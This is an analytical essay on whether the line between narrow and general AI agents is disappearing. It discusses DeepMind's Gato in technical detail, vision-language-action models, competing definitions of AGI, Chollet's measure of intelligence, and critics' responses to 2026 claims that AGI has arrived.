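# Is the line between narrow and general AI agents disappearing?

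## Narrow AI, general AI and the first generalist agents

Narrow AI is limited to one task or a small family of related tasks, such as recommending films or detecting card fraud. General AI, which researchers usually call artificial general intelligence or AGI, can do, or learn to do, most of the cognitive tasks that people can. For decades every working system was narrow. A laboratory that wanted software to play a video game and steer a robot arm built a separate program for each task. Single trained networks can now do both and interpret images as well. Some researchers conclude that the division between narrow and general systems is breaking down. Others answer that having many skills does not give a system a general mind, or that no single line ever divided the two.

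AlphaGo is a clear example of a narrow system. In 2016 the program, built by the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, by four games to one. It took a board position as input and returned a move. It could not hold a conversation or recognise a photograph, and it would have needed new training even to play chess.

The general end of the scale is harder to pin down because definitions of AGI differ in how much ability they require. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several. Gary Marcus's definition requires flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's, while another requires a system to outdo the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

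A generalist model is a single trained network that performs tasks in several domains. It is not necessarily general AI, because it might caption photographs, play fifty video games and stack blocks but fail at everything else. A specialist model is a network trained or tuned for one domain, such as robot manipulation.

An agent is a system that observes, chooses actions and observes their results over many steps. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that researchers have never settled on a standard definition. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven older and newer definitions in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The loosest, from Russell and Norvig's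 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat. A stricter one, from 2023, requires a system to act consistently in pursuit of goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance.

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into its next action. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward which action to take in each situation. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network.

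### Breadth, skill and autonomy

Arguments about generality often conflate three properties that can vary separately: how many kinds of task a system can do, how well it does them, and how far it acts without direction. AlphaGo was extraordinarily good at Go and could do almost nothing else, but it chose every move in a game without help. An early chatbot could attempt many kinds of task, with uneven skill, but acted only when prompted. A driverless taxi does one job without a human driver.

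"Levels of AGI", a classification proposed by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates these properties. It calls skill "performance" and grades it against human ability on five levels, from emerging to superhuman. AlphaGo is at the fourth level, as "virtuoso narrow AI". Breadth is "generality", the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance, so a system that looks broad at a low level may look narrow at a high one. Autonomy has a separate scale. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that this scale describes how people and the system interact and does not determine whether the system counts as general.

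Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also treat autonomy and generality as separate dimensions. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and adapt their grades of autonomy from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The lowest grade describes a system that can act only as its user dictates.

The "general" category in "Levels of AGI", as reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". This definition matters for arguments about robots because a system could count as general without performing any physical task, while a robot that had mastered a hundred chores would not qualify if it could not learn new skills.

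### One network, many kinds of data

DeepMind presented Gato in May 2022. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on agents with physical or simulated bodies, called it "the first big attempt" at a unified model for such agents. Earlier researchers had often reused one network design for many tasks but trained separate weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for each one. Gato used one set of weights for all its tasks (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, *A Generalist Agent*, 2022).

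Their method is adapted from language models. A language model breaks text into tokens, each an integer that stands for a fragment of a word, and learns to predict the next token from those before it. Reed and colleagues converted all their other data into similar sequences and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on the mixture.

| Data | Conversion | Token numbers |
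|---|---|---|
| Text | Word fragments from a vocabulary of 32,000 | 0 to 31,999 |
| Images | Squares of 16 × 16 pixels, left to right and top to bottom | None; a small image network turns each square straight into a vector |
| Button presses and other discrete values | Integers | 0 to 1,023 |
| Joint readings, torques and other continuous values | A number between −1 and 1, sorted into one of 1,024 equal bins | 32,000 to 33,023 |

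Some token numbers are used for both word fragments and button presses. Token 3, for example, can represent either, depending on the context.

The training data for control tasks came mostly from specialists. For most environments the researchers trained a separate reinforcement-learning agent and recorded what it observed and did, and they found it effective to keep only episodes that earned at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score. Gato then learned to imitate the recordings. Written out, the quantity that training reduces is

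$$L(\theta,\mathcal{B})=-\sum_{b}\sum_{l} m(b,l)\,\log p_\theta\!\left(s^{(b)}_l \mid s^{(b)}_1,\dots,s^{(b)}_{l-1}\right)$$

where $s^{(b)}_l$ is the token at position $l$ in sequence $b$ of the batch $\mathcal{B}$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network with weights $\theta$ gives it. The switch $m(b,l)$ is 1 for text and for recorded actions and 0 for everything else. Gato therefore learned which action the specialist took next, but had no training in predicting the next image or joint reading. It also received no reward and did no exploring of its own.

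About 85% of the network's training data was control data, and the rest was text and images. Because many tasks look alike, a quarter of the training sequences began with a sample from another episode of the same task to indicate which task it was. In testing, Reed and colleagues by default began each control task with a successful demonstration to show the model what to do.

In an Atari game, for example, the software cuts the current frame into squares. An image of 80 × 64 pixels, the size in the researchers' illustration, gives 20 of them. The image network converts each square into a vector and adds a code for its position. A separator token marks the end of the observation. From this sequence and any earlier frames and presses that still fit in the input, the transformer computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one. If it draws 3, the software presses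 the button that 3 stands for in the game's action specification, which the engineers supply and which also fixes how many tokens make up an action. The game then returns a new frame, which is added to the end of the sequence. With an image of that size, one step takes 22 tokens, so Gato's input of 1,024 tokens holds about 46 steps of play.

A step of the robot arm passes through the same weights. The arm stands over a red, a green and a blue block and has to put the red one on the blue one. Two cameras each deliver an image of 128 × 128 pixels, which makes 128 squares in all. Next come the sensor readings, such as the angles of the joints. The software first compresses each reading with the formula

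$$F(x)=\operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\log(100\,|x|+1)}{\log(25{,}600+1)}$$

which gives finer resolution to values near zero. A joint angle of 1.0 comes out as 0.455, falls into bin 744 and becomes token 32,744. After the separator the network produces an action: four velocity values for the arm and a command to the gripper. Here the conversion runs backwards. Token 32,640 means bin 640, or a velocity of about 0.25 on the scale from −1 to 1, and the robot's controller carries it out.

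The robot arm needs a new command 20 times a second, so Reed and colleagues kept Gato to 1.2 billion parameters (adjustable weights), small even by the standards of 2022, to make it fast enough. On the real robot, they also shortened the context length to 1, so the network in effect used only the present moment, and had it produce all the parts of an action at once.

### What Gato could do

Gato was trained on 604 tasks and reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of them. The "expert" was the specialist program that had supplied the training data, not a human. Each result is the average of 50 attempts, on a scale where random actions score 0% and the specialist scores 100%.

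The figure of 604 tasks overstates the variety in Gato's training. It appears to combine 596 control tasks with eight collections of text and images. Of the control tasks, 254 are levels of DeepMind Lab, which consists of three-dimensional mazes and puzzles, and most of those levels share almost the same map. Their designers meant them to test different skills, but versions of a level differ mainly in appearance, such as wall colour. Another 38 tasks use variants of three simulated walking bodies with limbs removed. Grouped by environment, Gato's control tasks form 16 datasets, several of which are versions of one another.

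Gato's skill varied a good deal across its tasks. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 of the 51 standard Atari games, and more than doubled it in 11. In BabyAI, where an agent follows written instructions in a grid world, it exceeded 80% of the expert score on nearly every level. It scored 75% on the hardest level, against 77% and 90% for two earlier systems that had trained on that level alone. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it exceeded 80% of the expert score on 35 of 45 tasks but exceeded 90% on only 3. It was weaker at conversation, where its replies were usually relevant but often superficial or wrong.

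Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same design and size on Atari games alone. This specialist beat the average human in 44 games, nearly twice as many as Gato. Reed and colleagues had kept Gato small so that it could control the robot, and they took the gap as a sign that a larger version might do better. The gap also means that, at that size, training on many kinds of task reduced the model's skill.

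The main test on the real robot arm used five sets of block shapes absent from the training data. Gato stacked the blocks in 50.2% of 1,000 attempts, ranging from 24.5% on the hardest set to 76.5% on the easiest. An earlier system trained by imitation for this task alone had succeeded in 49%. A difference that small could easily be chance, so the result is best read as a tie. It is still informative because Gato used the same weights for hundreds of other tasks. When the training data included the test shapes, an earlier version of Gato succeeded in 75.6% of attempts and the single-task system in 74.6%.

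A general system must also be able to learn new tasks, and here Gato's results were mixed. The researchers would have preferred in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task from demonstrations in its input while its weights stay unchanged. But the demonstrations were too long for enough of them to fit in the input. The researchers instead fine-tuned the model by continuing its training on between 1 and 1,000 demonstrations of the new task. They held out four tasks to test this and used a smaller version of Gato, with 364 million parameters, to save computation.

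Pretraining on all the data gave the best results on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and a simulated assembly job. In an apple-collecting game, adding data from other domains gave no visible improvement over pretraining only on other levels of the same environment. In Atari boxing, a network with no pretraining seemed to do better than any pretrained one, perhaps because the game looks so unlike the rest of the data.

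The strongest result came from the real arm. All of Gato's earlier robot data had shown the red block being stacked on the blue one, but the new task was to stack blue on green. The researchers recorded 500 demonstrations, less than three hours' worth, and fine-tuned the full-size model on them along with some simulated demonstrations, which improved performance. Gato then succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a network that learned the task from scratch succeeded once in 200. Earlier training had evidently given Gato something it could reuse, though the new task involved the same arm, kind of blocks and basic movement.

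Later systems have overtaken these 2022 results. But *Making Universal Policies Universal* (February 2025) still described Gato as the policy trained on the most diverse set of sequential decision tasks.

### Vision-language-action models and robots as tools

Gato was trained from scratch, learning language, vision and motor control together in a network small enough to run a robot in real time. Training a general policy this way takes a lot of computation, and researchers have since turned to building policies on models already trained on text and images, as *Making Universal Policies Universal* describes. In robotics, this approach has produced the vision-language-action model (VLA).

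A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network that can answer questions about pictures because it has trained on very large collections of images and text. Its developers then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Each recording pairs camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", with the movements that carried it out. The finished network takes in the current images and an instruction and outputs the next movements. Some VLAs output these as tokens, much as Gato did, while others have an added component that generates a short stretch of continuous motion. Because the original model can already recognise a cup, the robot recordings only have to connect that knowledge to movement. A VLA tuned only for manipulation is used as a specialist model, although it was built from a generalist one.

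A chat model can also operate a robot without any training on robot data, if engineers let it control the robot through tools. Lassiter and Bent describe tools as functions that an agent can call to fetch or send information. One function might move the gripper to a given point, and another might close it. The chat model receives a camera image and writes a request for one of these functions. Separate control software works out and executes the motor commands, then returns a report or a new image, which the model uses to choose its next request.

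A robot that runs on a VLA may look the same to a spectator as one operated by a chat model. In the VLA, as in Gato, the same weights interpret the image and produce the movement. The chat model does the planning but relies on separate control software to move the arm. A demonstration with a chat model is therefore evidence that a general-purpose model can plan physical work, but it is little evidence that one network has mastered both planning and motor skill.

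In August 2023, Silverton Consulting's *One agent to rule them all, Deepmind’s Gato* raised an early concern about Gato's combination of domains. It ended by warning that the difference between a generalist agent and a true AGI agent "starts to blur" as generalist models become more common and train in more domains. Its example was a model that could control a robot, play shooting games and analyse images, all in real time, which seemed not far from something an army could use as a killer robot.

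## The case that the line is disappearing

People who see the line blurring usually argue from whatever the newest model can do. Written out in full, their argument has four steps:

1. Narrow systems had one task, one kind of data and one form of output.
2. Single trained networks now cross all three limits.
3. Each new domain that a model masters leaves fewer tasks outside its reach.
4. No known property marks the point at which a generalist model becomes general AI.

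They conclude that the line between narrow and general AI is disappearing.

The first two steps have largely happened, with AlphaGo illustrating the first and Gato the second. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?*, a comment on Gato's release, noted that people could easily dismiss Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, because it could only play chess. The article accepted that this objection no longer worked, but still doubted that AGI was close, since nobody had a good definition of intelligence to test it against.

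Adding a domain does not necessarily leave fewer tasks outside a model's abilities. People keep inventing tasks, and training on more domains can reduce a model's skill, as Gato's Atari results showed. A network can also learn its 605th task without being any better prepared for the 606th. A long list of skills is therefore good evidence of breadth, but evidence of generality has to come from tasks that are not on the list.

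### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

"The line is disappearing" can mean any of three things:

- (a) Fewer of the AI systems in use are narrow.
- (b) The boundary between narrow and general AI is vague.
- (c) AI has crossed the boundary, so at least one existing system is general.

The only way to establish that fewer of the AI systems in use are narrow is to count them, measuring how much of AI's work narrow systems do and how that share has changed. Demonstrating a broad model isn't enough, because the model may not replace any narrow systems. A bank that replaces its fraud detector with a frontier model has one fewer narrow system, but the number stays the same if it keeps the detector and adds a chatbot. Specialized systems built from generalist models, such as vision-language-action models tuned only for manipulation, make counting harder.

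Showing that the boundary is vague requires borderline cases, which are systems that people cannot classify even when they agree on the definition and on everything the system can do. Much of the public disagreement over AGI arises instead because people use the term to mean different things. If one person means a system that can do most paid work and another means a system that learns as quickly as a child, they can disagree about the same model even if neither definition is vague.

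To show that AI has crossed the boundary, researchers need to define generality and set a threshold before testing, then show that a single system reaches that threshold. Successes spread over several systems do not show that any one of them is general.

None of these conclusions follows from another. One laboratory could have a single general system while everyone else used narrow ones. Every system in use could also be broad and still fall short of general AI.

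### Scale, and tasks that nobody trained for

On 14 May 2022, soon after DeepMind presented Gato, Nando de Freitas, a lead researcher there, wrote in a Twitter thread reproduced by The Next Web, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He said models still had to become bigger, safer and more efficient, with faster sampling, better memory, more kinds of data and more inventive data. He argued that solving these problems would deliver AGI, and that philosophical work on symbols would not help because large networks had no trouble creating and manipulating symbols by themselves.

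De Freitas was predicting that AI will cross the boundary, and he did not say that Gato had done so. His forecast is hard to test because he used "scale" to cover more than size. His list includes memory, which he called a subject for research, so he could count almost any later advance in neural networks as a success for scale.

The thread was a reply to an opinion piece in The Next Web, whose writer had compared Gato to a games console that stores 600 games. The writer saw Gato as a neat bundle of narrow models, whereas a general intelligence could learn new things without prior training. The comparison is wrong about how Gato works, since its tasks shared one set of weights and its earlier robot training helped it learn a new stacking task. The writer's point about Gato's limited scope is fairer, because engineers had chosen every task in the training set and Gato needed further training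 even for that small variation.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, draw the line in a similar place but put current AI on the general side. They argue that even training on many tasks yields only narrow intelligence, because the model stays within the tasks its engineers envisioned. They do not discuss Gato, but it was narrow by that standard.

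"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", a 2023 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, describes five kinds of generality in that year's language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude. The models covered almost any topic, performed many tasks, handled several types of data and worked in dozens of languages. They also took instructions, which matters most to the argument because a user could describe a task that no designer had foreseen and get a competent attempt. One of the essay's examples asks for "equiantonyms", a made-up word for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters.

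Agüera y Arcas and Norvig therefore reject the fourth step of the argument. They think a known property does separate general systems from narrow ones, namely the ability to take on a new task from a description or a few examples. They draw an analogy to ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was slow and unreliable by later standards but could be programmed for any calculation, unlike earlier machines such as the Differential Analyzer.

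The same essay calls general intelligence continuous, and this sits awkwardly with a sharp threshold. It cites work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, who found that apparent jumps in ability can come from the scoring. A simple calculation shows how. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each digit right, independently, with probability $p$. A test that accepts only perfect answers gives the model an expected score of

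$$p^5$$

If a model has an independent probability $p$ of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right, and gets credit only when all five are right, its expected score rises from 3% to 33% to 77% as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95. With credit for each correct digit, the scores would be 50%, 80% and 95%, and the improvement would look gradual. The ability to follow a new instruction may have grown gradually too. If so, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig have identified a real difference between AlphaGo and ChatGPT, but not a point at which one kind of system becomes the other.

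Their claim is also limited to information tasks that a person can pose and answer in language and that have measurable results. They note that manual labour remained a major challenge for the most sophisticated AI.

Agüera y Arcas has since separated generality from skill. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), that "we got AGI when we started to have language". On this view, a pocket calculator is narrow despite its superhuman skill, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. This makes the claim that AI has crossed the line easier to defend but less informative, because a system could attempt everything, do most of it badly and still qualify as general. Under the definitions in "Levels of AGI", the models of 2023 could be general at a low level of performance and narrow at a higher one.

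### Claims that AI has already crossed

In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks make a more demanding case. The four, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Johnson explains in the University of California's account that they require both breadth across domains and strong performance within them. They do not require a humanlike design, nor do they require perfection or mastery of every field, which no person has.

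Chen and his colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest tier, at the level of the Turing test, consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier consists of gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They argue that frontier language models reach the expert tier, and that requiring the top tier would disqualify nearly every human.

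This comes much closer than de Freitas's thread to supporting a claim that the line has been crossed, because it has a definition and a standard of comparison. But philosophers who discussed it under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* found gaps. Daniel Story pointed out that the commentary defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. Some human cognitive tasks involve controlling movement, so a system that can't do this fails part of the definition. Chen and his colleagues could fix this by restricting the definition to non-physical tasks, as "Levels of AGI" does, but their claim would then no longer cover robots.

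Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table could give the right typed answer to every question without being intelligent at all. His objection is serious for anyone who infers a mind from good answers, but weaker against a definition based only on what a system can do. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Gary Marcus replies that much of the case rests on benchmarks, which test specific capabilities under controlled conditions.

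The claims about GPT-6 Astra came with much less argument. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Brockman replied that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one" (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026).

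Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials. The company's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gives OpenAI's definition as systems generally smarter than humans. A model could meet that definition but not the charter's, which requires autonomy and, as worded, includes physical work. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch.

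AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of whole workflows. These are broad abilities, but the percentage of tasks completed does not by itself show that Astra outperforms people who do such work for a living. ARC Prize, whose ARC-AGI-3 test uses unfamiliar games, cautioned that even a score at or near the test's maximum would not prove AGI. AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with other models' work. For example, OpenAI attributed its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, to a more capable internal system.

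Marcus and Miles Brundage had already proposed ten very different tasks and said that success in at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. By Marcus's count, Astra succeeded at one or two. One critic's scoring does not settle the matter, but he used a standard that Astra could have met.

Public claims have since grown larger. On 22 November 2026 Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived, without naming the model he meant. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

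### Vague boundaries and clear cases

Even if no property marks the point where a generalist becomes general, it does not follow that the two are the same. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but there is still a difference between a bald man and one with a full head of hair.

Philosophers know the faulty inference as a sorites argument, after the Greek word for a heap. Let $N(k)$ mean that a system competent at $k$ kinds of task is narrow. The argument then assumes

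$$N(1)\quad\text{and}\quad N(k)\Rightarrow N(k+1)\ \text{for every } k$$

Adding one more task never seems enough to make a narrow system general. But if it never is enough, no system can ever be general, no matter how many tasks it masters. By the same reasoning, taking away one task at a time from a system that does everything would never make it narrow, so even AlphaGo would count as general. Reasoning that leads to both conclusions cannot show that the distinction between narrow and general is empty.

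Chen and his colleagues avoid this mistake. They concede that any exact threshold is arbitrary and argue from clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it. A vague threshold can still be crossed. A man with thick hair at 20 and none at 60 has become bald, even though he didn't become bald on any particular day. The novelist Robin Sloan, whom Willison (2026) quotes, takes this position on AI. He writes that generality has been achieved but that "when exactly it arrived, we'll never know". The position is coherent, but it needs independent evidence that current systems are clear cases of generality.

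There are signs that some models are now borderline cases of general AI. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a review of a newer Anthropic model, defines AGI in advance as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. Its author tested the model on several difficult projects and concluded that it was "almost" AGI, because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Because the definition uses "most" twice, reasonable judges could disagree about whether a model meets it even if they shared all the results.

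But the definition of general AI was just as vague in 2016. That caused little trouble then because AlphaGo was so far from the boundary between narrow and general. More systems are close to that boundary now, which has exposed the vagueness.

Defenders can reply that the clear cases of narrow AI are becoming less important. Sloan contrasts language models with landmark systems that each served a particular purpose, from the Perceptron, an early neural network, to AlphaGo and the protein-structure model AlphaFold. If the systems that matter most are now all broad, a distinction that clearly classifies AlphaGo and a calculator as narrow doesn't help much in telling those broad systems apart.

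The reply is persuasive about the frontier, where a buyer or regulator learns almost nothing about how Astra and Fable 5.2 differ from hearing that both are "not narrow". Extending it beyond the frontier would require the count called for in conclusion (a). Films still need recommending and card payments still need checking, and widespread discussion of a chatbot does not show that narrow systems have stopped doing that work. Even if broad systems replaced every narrow one, the upper end of the scale would remain, because humans would still be a clear case of general intelligence and one could still ask which of their abilities a given model lacks.

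## The case that many skills do not add up to general intelligence

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and observers can treat the skill as a sign of a wider ability to learn. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the Google researcher François Chollet (2019) argued that this inference fails for machines, because developers can make a system skilled at one task without giving it any ability to handle others.

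Developers can give a program skill by building in knowledge. An engineer who studies one type of IQ puzzle and writes a program that solves it has shown intelligence, but the program is useless for other types of puzzle. Developers can also add training data. Chollet imagines a table that stores a good action for every recorded situation in a video game and, in a new situation, returns the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited recordings, such a table could master any video game but would be no help with anything else.

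His real example is OpenAI Five, which played the team battle game Dota 2 and beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Developers can add breadth in the same way, one dataset at a time. DeepMind supplied Gato with recordings for every control task in its training, so by Chollet's argument the number of tasks is weak evidence of Gato's ability to learn. The new stacking task that Gato learned on the real robot arm after fine-tuning is better evidence.

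### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a chosen range of tasks. A more intelligent system gets more skill out of the same starting knowledge and the same experience, on tasks that differ from its training. In simplified form, each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

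and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks, weighted by how much the evaluator values each one. The terms have specific meanings:

- **Skill** is how well the system performs the task after learning it.
- **Generalization difficulty** is how far the behaviour needed in the test departs from the simplest behaviour that would have worked in training, given what the system started with. It is zero if the training solution already works.
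- **Priors** are the relevant knowledge in the system before it begins learning the task.
- **Experience** is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives while learning.

Chollet measures these quantities by the length of computer programs. Let $S$ be the shortest program that plays a game well enough, $A$ the agent in its starting state, $H(S)$ the length of $S$, and $H(S\mid A)$ the length of the shortest program that produces $S$ with $A$ available for free. Then

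$$\text{priors}=\frac{H(S)-H(S\mid A)}{H(S)}$$

If $S$ is 1,000 bits long and the agent's starting state reduces the missing part to 400 bits, its priors are 0.6. If the best program for the practice rounds reduces the missing part further, to 100 bits, the generalization difficulty is 0.1. A model incurs almost no penalty for irrelevant knowledge, such as knowing French in a driving game.

Suppose two agents reach the same score in a new game, one after 10 minutes of play and the other after 1,000 hours. They have equal skill. To compare their efficiency, assume that the game is equally unfamiliar to both, that neither started with useful knowledge and that every minute of play supplied the same amount of relevant new information. The second agent then needed

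$$\frac{1{,}000\times 60}{10}=6{,}000$$

times the experience, and the first is 6,000 times as efficient a learner. A table of final scores would show a tie.

Playing time only approximates the information an agent receives, because replaying a level it has already mastered adds nothing to its experience in Chollet's sense. Prior knowledge can change the comparison much more. If both agents had started with knowledge equivalent to 90 minutes of play, the ratio would be 60,090 to 100, or about 601. If only the faster agent had prior knowledge, and it was equivalent to 59,990 minutes of play, the two would be equally efficient.

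Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet also considers it impractical to account fully for prior knowledge, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. He designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), around knowledge that people probably have from birth, such as the idea that objects persist.

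A more basic objection is that efficient learning may be only part of intelligence. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. This matters for AGI because a system that could already do most human cognitive tasks would count as general under the usual definition, however inefficiently it had learned them. Chollet offers his definition as a guide for research and does not claim that it is the only correct one.

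### The first-step fallacy

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, rejects the idea that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. She notes that people have described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3 as first steps towards general AI. She writes that when people see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area, they often assume the whole field is that much closer to general AI.

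The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the assumption that every AI system sits somewhere on a path to true AI, which makes even a trivial improvement look like progress. He called this the "first-step fallacy", a term coined by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus quoted his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

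The comparison challenges the claim that each domain a model masters leaves fewer tasks outside its reach. A monkey that climbs taller trees does get higher, but it needs something other than climbing to reach the moon. Dreyfus and Mitchell identify common sense as what AI is missing. For Mitchell, this includes an infant's basic knowledge of space, time, causality and other agents, as well as the ability to form abstract concepts and draw analogies from experience. She argues that neural networks often learn shortcuts instead, statistical associations that produce correct answers in training but fail in unfamiliar situations.

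Unlike Mitchell, Chollet treats generality as a spectrum, but he denies that greater skill at particular tasks moves a system along it. Both agree that a growing list of mastered tasks cannot measure how far a system is from general AI.

The monkey analogy is persuasive because everyone knows that climbing trees does not lead to the moon, but nobody has comparable knowledge about where AI methods lead. In 2021 Mitchell listed holding a conversation among the things that had proved hardest for machines. Larger successors to GPT-3, one of her examples of a supposed first step, have since made fluent conversation routine, so that step did lead to much broader systems. Deep Blue fits her argument better, since neither the program nor the knowledge gained in building it was of much use beyond similar board games.

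### Marcus on Gato and Astra

Within days of Gato's release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Nando de Freitas's claim that "the game is over." His *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* describes systems such as Gato as substituting massive amounts of data for intelligence. Marcus acknowledged that Gato could combine text, images and actions as no earlier system had, but noted that it mixed moments of brilliance with complete incomprehension. He wrote that he would take his own children to a neurologist if they routinely made such errors.

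His main objection was that success on some problems does not guarantee that the same strategy will solve the rest. He thought it especially unsafe to assume so because critics had identified some of the failures in 1988, including trouble combining familiar parts in new ways. The image generator DALL-E 2, for example, struggled with a request for a red cube on top of a blue one. Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* describes a driving system that recognised people and stop signs separately but did not slow down for an unfamiliar combination of the two. Developers would find it hard to cover every such combination with data, because a thousand familiar things can form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three.

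Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* replied that for about ten years people had expected larger models to stop improving, but the improvements had continued. It argued that the failures of smaller models were weak evidence against a brain-sized model reasoning as well as a brain, though it did not claim that such a model certainly would. This fairly answers anyone who treats a current error as a permanent limit, but it does not show which errors further scaling will remove.

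When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that reports suggested a genuine advance, but that the key unknown was how robust its abilities were. He expected it to do best in domains where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also warned that success on the ARC-AGI tests would not prove that a system was AGI, despite their name. Mitchell had made a similar complaint about the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", on which machines outscored people although their general ability to understand language was still well below that of humans.

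Marcus later argued that Astra fell short of conventional definitions of AGI because its progress in areas such as programming did not establish general ability, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). In a post reproduced in New Savanna's *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Valerio Capraro, who had written with Marcus on earlier AGI claims, stated the underlying objection that good performance on benchmarks is different from the ability to handle novelty.

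The launch-day criticism was mostly about missing evidence. Marcus called his assessment very tentative and complained that enthusiasts had received early access while sceptics had not. His doubts about Astra's robustness were reasons to test it, but he had not yet shown that it wasn't robust.

Astra also reopened Marcus's dispute with de Freitas about symbols. In 2022 Marcus rejected de Freitas's claim that neural networks could easily create and manipulate symbols. Four years later, reports described Astra building explicit symbolic models of unfamiliar games, which record the state of a level and what each control does. Marcus saw this as vindication because he had long argued that AI needs such models. De Freitas could also claim vindication if the network learned to build them through training. OpenAI has disclosed little about how Astra works, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this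 ability came from training and how much from other components.

### Learning from the prompt, and training on almost everything

Defenders of current models can accept Chollet's definition and argue that the models meet it. Their evidence is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the input alone. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig discuss a small example, a request for "equiantonyms". A model that follows a new rule after reading one sentence has acquired a skill from very little experience.

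Sceptics can use Chollet's formula to argue that the model may need only one sentence because its earlier training supplied most of the solution, in which case its priors are large. But only relevant priors count, so having read a large part of the internet does not make a model's quick learning unimpressive unless that reading contained something close to the new task. Researchers can test this by inventing tasks after training has finished, keeping them private and varying how closely they resemble published ones. If performance collapses as the resemblance decreases, the model was relying mainly on what it already had.

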